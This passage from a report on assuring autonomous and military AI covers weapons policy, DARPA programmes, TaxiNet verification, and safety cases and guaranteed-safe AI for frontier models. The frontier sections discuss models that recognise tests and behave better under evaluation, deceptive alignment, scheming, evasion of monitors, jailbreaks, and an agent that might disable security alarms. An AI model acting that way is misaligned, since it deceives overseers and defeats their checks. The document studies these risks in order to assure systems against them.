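The update could change which systems need senior review. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of sensors, software and weapons that finds and attacks a target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update. The wider definition would suit safety engineers, because a dangerous decision can arise in software outside the weapon itself. But the same reviewers would also have to assess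 more systems and more frequent software changes.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The bill would also require human judgement but does not define it.

Another dispute concerns who may limit a system's use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has tried to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Whichever side is right, tests of a model that summarises maintenance reports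 provide no evidence that it can select targets, even if both uses are lawful.

### Britain's rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules apply to military AI in general, so they would cover a neural network used to taxi an unarmed aircraft. They require teams to manage safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and they make named senior officers accountable for the system's responsible use.

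Britain already had a similar arrangement for aircraft. After the Nimrod inquiry, the ministry introduced "duty holders", senior people who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. A duty holder must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Personal accountability discourages an organisation from treating the safety case as a formality, but the duty holder still depends on specialists to explain the evidence about a neural network.

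### The AI-flown F-16

Approving a test flight means accepting a much more limited risk than approving operational service. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had controlled a modified US Air Force F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of a group that the Air Force and DARPA are converting under a programme called VENOM. A human pilot stayed in the cockpit to monitor the agent and could return to ordinary control with a switch.

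In DARPA's earlier Air Combat Evolution programme, an AI agent flew the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind research aircraft, in a dogfight. Engineers have now automated the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changing its core software, so they can convert more aircraft and try different agents in them.

The flight shows that the conversion works well enough for supervised tests, but not how reliable the agent is. DARPA's announcement omits the number of flights, the number of times a pilot took over and any description of the agent's mistakes. Even 100 flights without a failure would support only a weak claim about reliability.

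The pilot's presence also makes the results hard to apply to uncrewed aircraft. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is both the monitor and the fallback. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous manoeuvre on one flight in 50 and the pilot corrects it every time. The test programme would have a perfect safety record, but an uncrewed aircraft with the same agent would need another way to survive those manoeuvres. The most useful figure would therefore be how often the pilot intervened, with a judgement of what would have happened otherwise.

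DARPA plans to use the aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which will test combat beyond visual range and test several agents at once. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme at the time, said that many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

### Did Assured Autonomy meet its targets?

The cut in physical trials was one of four illustrative targets in DARPA's 2017 briefing, none of which bound the teams.

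| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system | More than 10 dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 components |
| Monitoring overhead | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, as a share of the starting point | 10,000–100,000 trials | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

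A dimension here is a quantity that describes the system's state, such as speed or heading. Published work on camera-based systems has handled far fewer than 100 dimensions. Katz and colleagues' proof for the small TaxiNet had only two state variables and one perception network. Dividing 20 variables as finely as they divided two would give about $10^{42}$ cells, so even the first-phase target requires a different method. Verifiers can handle networks with many thousands of pixels, but usually only for a single pass through the network and small changes to one image. A team could report very different numbers depending on what it counted as a dimension.

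Overhead is the share of a system's normal computing resources that the monitors use. Public accounts of the Collins demonstration focus on whether its monitors intervened, so they don't show whether the team met the 10% target. Average overhead would be a poor measure of safety anyway, because a monitor could use 2% of the processor over a whole flight and still miss a critical deadline. De Niza and colleagues' drone would have missed such a deadline without its second safeguard.

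Adding conditional evidence can also make a case worse, because each monitored condition can raise false alarms. Suppose a case has 1,000 monitored conditions, and each raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. The software would then wrongly withdraw some piece of evidence about once an hour. If the top claim depended on all the evidence, the aircraft would have to slow down or stop each time. Denney and colleagues' published TaxiNet examples show how the mechanism works, but not how it behaves with that many conditions.

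A convincing result for the last target, a thousandfold reduction in testing, would compare the number of physical trials needed with and without the new tools to support the same claim with the same confidence. The TaxiNet studies instead report failures found, cells proved safe and violations detected. These are real advances, but they don't show a thousandfold reduction.

The programme began physical demonstrations earlier than in its sample plan. In its briefing, DARPA used an autonomous ship as the example and planned only simulations for the first two phases, but Boeing's aircraft taxied live and avoided an obstacle in the first phase.

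### Where the tools went

Other research groups have used several of the tools. For example, *D4+* uses VerifAI in its driving tests, and Abeywickrama and colleagues use AdvoCATE's format in their work on an inspection robot. The taxiing problem has become a standard test, used in the annual verification competition and in GE's work for the FAA.

Use in an approved product would be stronger evidence of success. The closest documented case is Collins's agreement with the FAA on the cruising-altitude network. Collins led one of the DARPA teams, and Cofer has written about both projects, so the company plausibly applied what it had learned. But Bezzecchi and colleagues do not credit the DARPA programme, and a level D advisory network needs far less evidence than one that steers an aircraft.

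### ANSR and ASIMOV

Assured Autonomy mostly left neural networks as they were and built proofs, monitors and arguments around them. Its successor, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), tries to change the learned component itself by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which software applies explicit rules to explicit facts.

On a runway, a network might detect a truck, and a written rule might then forbid the aircraft to enter that stretch. Engineers can trace the rule to a safety requirement and test it in the ordinary way, which restores some of the assurance that DO-178C loses with a pure network. Rules can also expose errors, such as when the network's output shows the aircraft jumping 3 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. But if the network misses the truck, the rule never applies, so ANSR makes the decisions easier to assure than the perception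 they depend on.

In 2024, DARPA chose the first teams for ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system would follow military ethical standards in it. The programme does not build weapons. Testers might start with a simple simulated mission, then move civilians closer to the target or make the commander's orders harder to interpret, and record when the system's behaviour becomes unacceptable.

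Such measurements could give the officials who review weapons firmer evidence than a general assurance that a system is ethical. People would still have to decide which answers are right. If experienced commanders disagree about whether an attack is proportionate, a high score may only mean that the system's answers match those of the people who wrote the test. As with a network's accuracy, a good average could hide a few serious violations.

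### York's influence on the rules

York's work has reached standards writers more directly, because its main product is guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues name three outside sources that the committee considered for ARP6983/ED-324: York's AMLAS, a French white paper on machine learning in certified systems, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Along with the British defence, health-service and road-vehicle guidance that York researchers cite, this is good evidence that standards writers read and use York's work.

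York's contribution to the aviation standard is harder to gauge. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not attribute particular clauses to AMLAS, and important terms such as learning assurance also appear in EASA's guidance. York's methods and the draft standard have much in common, including requirements for data and checks on the installed model, but engineers facing the same problem could have reached these independently. A manufacturer that follows AMLAS will have much of the material regulators are likely to ask for, but it must still agree with them on what counts as compliance.

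## Applying these methods to advanced general-purpose AI

TaxiNet is easier to assure than most AI because it does one job in one kind of place. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, has no such limits. The same model may answer a patient's question about a rash, write software, and run for hours as an agent that takes actions in a company's computer systems. Some assurance steps carry over fairly well to such a model, but others depend on limits it does not have.

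### Which steps carry over

The operating context for a taxiing aircraft can be described on one page. A developer who releases a general-purpose model to the public cannot write such a description, because users choose the tasks and some of them retrain the model. A company that builds a product on the model is better placed to write one. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, mention a language model that plans voyages for autonomous ships. Its engineers could specify the waters, vessels and weather in the usual way.

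Hazards are also hard to list without a context, so developers list dangerous capabilities instead. McDermid and colleagues compared two such frameworks. Google DeepMind's covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. OpenAI's was similar but included persuasion and left out AI research. A safety engineer would not call any of these capabilities a hazard. The closest equivalent in aviation is a "particular risk", such as an engine that bursts and cuts fuel, power and hydraulic lines at the same time.

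A chatbot has no obvious counterpart to "stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline". A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is less exact, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can still specify some narrower properties exactly, such as that an agent never sends a file outside the company's network.

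The trusted fallback partly applies to general-purpose AI. A chatbot can decline to answer, which is as simple as a vehicle braking. But nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a user has read them, or recover a model's weights (the numbers set in training) once a thief has copied them. Stopping an agent halfway through a change to a database may also leave the database unusable.

The monitor is a bigger problem. Collins could check TaxiNet against a GPS receiver, which doesn't use images. Judging whether a chemistry answer is dangerous takes a good grasp of chemistry, so the monitor is usually another language model. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so they could fail together.

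It is also hard to find a stable version of a general-purpose AI system to assess. Conventional assurance concentrates on a single decision to deploy and gives later updates less scrutiny. Frontier developers release new models often, so test records quickly go out of date.

### When a model recognises a test

Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. This assumption can fail by accident, for example if TaxiNet's simulator draws the runway differently from the real one. A capable language model can also violate it systematically, by detecting cues that it is being tested and behaving better in response. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing therefore struggles to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under evaluation while pursuing other goals.

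Suppose a model misbehaves on a share $q$ of the tasks it treats as real, recognises a share $r$ of its tests, and always behaves well on those. Then

$$\text{failure rate in testing} = (1-r)\,q.$$

Suppose a model fails 5% of the tasks it takes for real work ($q$), but recognizes 99% of tests as tests ($r$) and passes all of those. It then fails 0.05% of its tests, or about one in 2,000. In real use it fails one task in 20, provided that it never mistakes real work for a test. Running more tests would give a more precise estimate of the test failure rate, but would not reveal the higher rate in real use. Engineers can reweight an aircraft's results if too few test runs took place at dusk, but they cannot do this when the relevant condition is whether the model believes it is being tested, which they cannot observe directly.

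A model's ability to recognise tests can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Most of that fall may be real. But if a model schemed on 20% of tasks it treated as real and never on tests it recognised, training that only raised the share of tests it recognised from 50% to 95% would cut the measured rate from 10% to 1% without reducing scheming in real use.

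Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by reusing past conversations with users. This works better for ordinary tasks than for rare, serious ones, because testers can't give a model control of a real power grid. Testers can also tell a model to try to get past the monitors and count how often it succeeds. Whether the model recognises the test matters less in this case, because the testers have asked for the misbehaviour, but it still matters if the model deliberately makes a weak attempt.

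### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy distinguish two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. Upstream safety is the work frontier developers do on the model itself, before anyone knows all its uses. Much of this work relies on red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses.

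| | Downstream | Upstream |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts assess | A system in a stated context | A model's capabilities, largely without a context |
| How they identify risks | They trace hazards to causes and effects | They consider what a capability could do to society if unchecked |
| Main controls | Redundant and diverse parts, with strict development of critical ones | Tests, red teams, further training and filters |

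Car makers already do something like upstream analysis for parts that could go into many vehicles. One of the York researchers advised on one such part, a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

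McDermid and colleagues therefore propose that upstream model developers describe the general ways a model departs from what people intend, such as reward hacking, and that downstream product engineers work out the consequences in their own context. Engineers already use prompt words such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" for this kind of analysis. For the ship's voyage planner, these might lead them to consider a route that leaves out a detour round a wind farm, adds an unwanted port call, demands more speed than the ship can manage, or suits a different ship. The researchers call the idea speculative, partly because it is often unclear what a general-purpose model is departing from.

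Context also affects how worrying a test result is. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk models out of their safety rules, succeeded in tens of percent of cases in some evaluations, while conventional safety targets may allow one failure in a million operations. That gap would be alarming in a model that helps run a laboratory, but much less so in one that suggests recipes.

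For the most severe harms, even a few incidents would be too many. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each activation of a safeguard as an incident, much as TaxiNet's operators could count large deviations from the centreline. A target for these incidents limits the risk of severe harm only if the safeguards rarely fail together, but one cleverly worded request might get past them all.

York's BIG argument, which stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded, applies the same thinking to the whole safety case. University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025) describes it as covering both the technology and the people and organisations around it. McDermid and colleagues sketch a modular case along these lines, with four arguments:

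- an ethics argument, in which safety is weighed against concerns such as fairness and privacy;
- a system argument about hazards and controls in the place of use;
- an argument about any model built for a specific purpose, for which York offers AMLAS;
- an argument about the general-purpose model, based mainly on evaluations and red teams.

This suits the voyage planner well. But when the public uses a model directly, there is little context for the system argument, so assurance depends mostly on the last argument. If the model can recognise when it is being tested, that also weakens the evidence for this argument more than the evidence for the others.

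### SimLingo, a car that takes instructions

Driving systems built on vision-language models fall between the two fields because they have a definite job but also accept instructions in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at York University in Canada (not the University of York), built a safety case for one such system, SimLingo, which uses a camera and produces driving actions and a written commentary.

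They started with the car industry's usual hazard analysis. They listed five functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they considered what would happen if a function failed, and how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They then extended the method with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. They based their two reusable arguments on this analysis, one about rejecting dangerous instructions and the other about accepting safe ones.

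A car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first argument but not the second. The team justifies the second partly by saying that SimLingo would otherwise get penalty points in its simulator. On a road, a better reason would be that ignoring a passenger who says "pull over" can be dangerous.

The narrow task helps a great deal because its nine driving situations are few enough to analyse one by one. But passengers can still give open-ended instructions. For example, a passenger who says "keep up with my brother's car" may be asking for several manoeuvres without naming any, and some of them may be illegal. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work.

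The case's top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but its stated context is the CARLA driving simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, so it supports a claim about simulated roads only. Under the published procedure, engineers search the system's documents for evidence to support each lowest-level goal, but there is no separate step to look for evidence against it. The team expects the goals to expose gaps, but a hurried author could easily find something to cite for each one.

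### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier AI researchers began to adopt safety cases in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described sixteen arguments a developer might use. They rated each on how soon it would be practical, how much confidence it could give and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three. The building blocks were of four types:

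- **Inability:** the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** existing measures would prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges that the model does not pose a catastrophic risk.

The control argument closely resembles runtime assurance, with the model as the untrusted component. The inability argument has no real equivalent for TaxiNet, because TaxiNet can always steer an aircraft off the runway. Lee and colleagues also separate claims about capability from claims that hold only under stated constraints. McDermid and colleagues are most doubtful about the deference argument, because the adviser could share the model's faults or learn to game its own evaluation.

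*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) urged developers to start producing and sharing safety cases, and governments to encourage this. It also warned that developers and regulators would need enough capacity to review the cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic that year. By 2025, its researchers and their collaborators had published outline cases about cyberattack capability, control measures and safeguards against misuse, and one that used debate between AI systems to support a claim of alignment.

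Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that work on safety cases for frontier AI uses too little of the established safety case method. They say it mostly tries to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found a serious problem. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but they make aircraft safe through design decisions taken over many years. The researchers argue that a frontier safety case should start before training and cover choices such as which data to filter out, or whether to use an architecture whose reasoning people can't read.

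Feakins and colleagues also question how frontier researchers define hazards. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that involve billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause harm on that scale. A safety engineer would normally list such a goal as a hazard from the start and rate its severity separately.

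This criticism seems right about the main gap, though the outlines were early research and some of them mention development and monitoring. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the rigour of the evaluation methods. They are less convincing on "risk cases", in which a red team argues that the system is unsafe. They object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, but the original proposal was to replace safety cases with them, while Clymer and colleagues wanted both. McDermid and colleagues had thought that using both might have considerable merit, and Habli is an author of both York papers.

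### York's example of a frontier safety case

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context. They consider two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, and output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their argument then covers controls at each stage of the model's life.

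| Stage | Deceptive alignment | Weapons-related output |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Training makes the model's written reasoning more faithful | Developers filter the training data, then train the model not to reveal what it still learned |
| Deployment | Researchers examine the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises tests | Written rules and automated oversight limit the model's answers |
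| After deployment | Monitors look for unfaithful reasoning in a sample of use | Monitors look for dangerous answers, and developers restrict access and fine-tuning |

The weapons branch also shows how to deal with residual risk, the risk that remains after each control. Developers cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so they train the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. Because that is unreliable, they also train it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Training on human ratings can also make the model flatter its users, and a named risk owner has to decide whether to accept this.

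The example is a template, with "X%" in place of results. Several of the proposed results are also relative, such as a percentage fall in harmful answers compared with earlier models. Cutting dangerous answers from 1,000 a month to 100 would be a 90% improvement, but it would not rule out one of the remaining 100 leading to a catastrophe.

Under SACE, deceptive alignment counts as a possible cause of hazardous scenarios, as do TaxiNet's wrong position estimates. The description of a hazardous scenario would include what the model was doing and what it could affect. For example, an agent that maintains a company's security software might switch off the alarms. Denying the agent access to the alarms would prevent that scenario whether or not the model was deceptive, but this safeguard is easy to miss if the hazard list contains only "deceptive alignment".

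The method is also hard to apply to the most extreme harms. Risk combines probability and severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that any chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. They suggest reducing such a risk as far as reasonably practicable. But that means comparing the cost of a reduction with its benefit, and no finite cost could exceed an infinite benefit. Someone would first have to decide what probability of extinction, if any, is tolerable.

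### Risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that companies should centre their disclosures on risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report would collect the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and questions the company cannot answer. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review the report and check what the company had removed before publishing it.

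Greenblatt expects safety cases to encourage confirmation bias, especially because a company that failed to make a good case would probably release the model anyway. The strongest reply is that developers should bear the burden of proof, because scarce evidence is then a reason to stop rather than to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would stop a company from releasing its model. Developers could still write a safety case, and the risk report would include it along with criticism.

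Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That addresses the document's contents but not the incentive. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse approval, but a frontier developer that judges its own case has no such check. A risk report doesn't provide one either, though it may give outsiders better grounds to demand it.

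By 2026, at least one developer had adopted the format. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, examines the company's first risk report, which is 104 pages long and organised by type of catastrophic risk. The report informs the decision to release a model but does not automatically block release. The commentary finds some risks conspicuously absent and proposes a section on "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission. Reviewers of a TaxiNet hazard list would likewise want a reason if it left out crosswinds.

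### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to rely less on tests and more on proof. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple's co-authors include Sanjit Seshia, one of the Berkeley researchers who investigated TaxiNet's failures, and Clark Barrett, who worked on the 2026 emergency-braking proofs.

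Those braking proofs already have this structure. The equations of motion and the image generator make up the world model, and the specification is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. For a more general system, the verifier could check each proposed action before it takes effect. The guarantee would then not depend on how the AI had behaved in tests, so it would hold even if the AI had recognised them. It would still depend on the world model and the specification.

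Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which means no model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is only level 1, and the image generators used for taxiing and braking seem to belong there. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4 it is a proven simplification of the laws of physics. They also grade specifications, from level 0 for none to level 7 for everything people might want. On that scale, a hand-written limit such as "stay on the runway" is level 3.

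The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps remains safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a system takes one step a second and each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the probability of no error is 99.4% after a minute, 70% after an hour and close to zero after a day. Developers could therefore authorise the system for short periods and verify it again before each renewal. They could also prove only that a simpler controller can always recover control, as in runtime assurance.

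### Objections to the world model and the specification

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified representation of the world. Dickson's example is NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the surface safely.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's supporters, accepts that no model matches the world perfectly but argues that a perfect match isn't necessary. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can still be correct. Similarly, a world model can allow for every action a person might take instead of predicting one. Engineers would then prove that the system is safe whichever action the person takes.

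Such a model can be too cautious to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and might move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. They could reach its path in two-thirds of a second. Even if the car starts braking immediately, at 8 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it is travelling below about 19 km/h. A verifier that allowed for every possible movement would therefore reject ordinary driving past a pavement. To permit such driving, engineers would have to assume that pedestrians rarely step out without looking, and the proof would depend on that assumption.

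Human psychology is harder still, and a commenter on the same reply asks how anyone could write a sound model of it or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A limit on walking speed is easy to justify from measurements, but there is no comparable limit on what a persuasive argument could lead someone to do. This matters because many uses of frontier AI mostly involve talking to people.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But people might still be unable to read or audit the model the AI relied on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) finds that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe to use, because errors in planning, control or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026)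 proposes that agents build a symbolic model alongside the learned one, so that software can analyse the symbolic model and measure how much the two differ. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this approach, but not on tasks as varied as those a frontier model performs.

Another commenter, responding to the reply on LessWrong, argues that useful guarantees of this kind are unrealistic and that runtime monitoring would be pointless if they existed. The second point is weak, because even a sound proof, such as the one about a taxiing aircraft's brakes, needs a monitor to check that its assumptions hold.

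The approach is most promising for software, where engineers can often define exactly what a program must do and a computer can check the proof. AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs since 2024, which reduces the effort needed for verification. Even sceptics of the wider proposal see value in using AI to make software more secure. Proving that a program never reads memory outside its assigned area would remove a common route for cyberattacks, including attacks by other AI systems. This proof would not require anyone to define harm or model a human mind.
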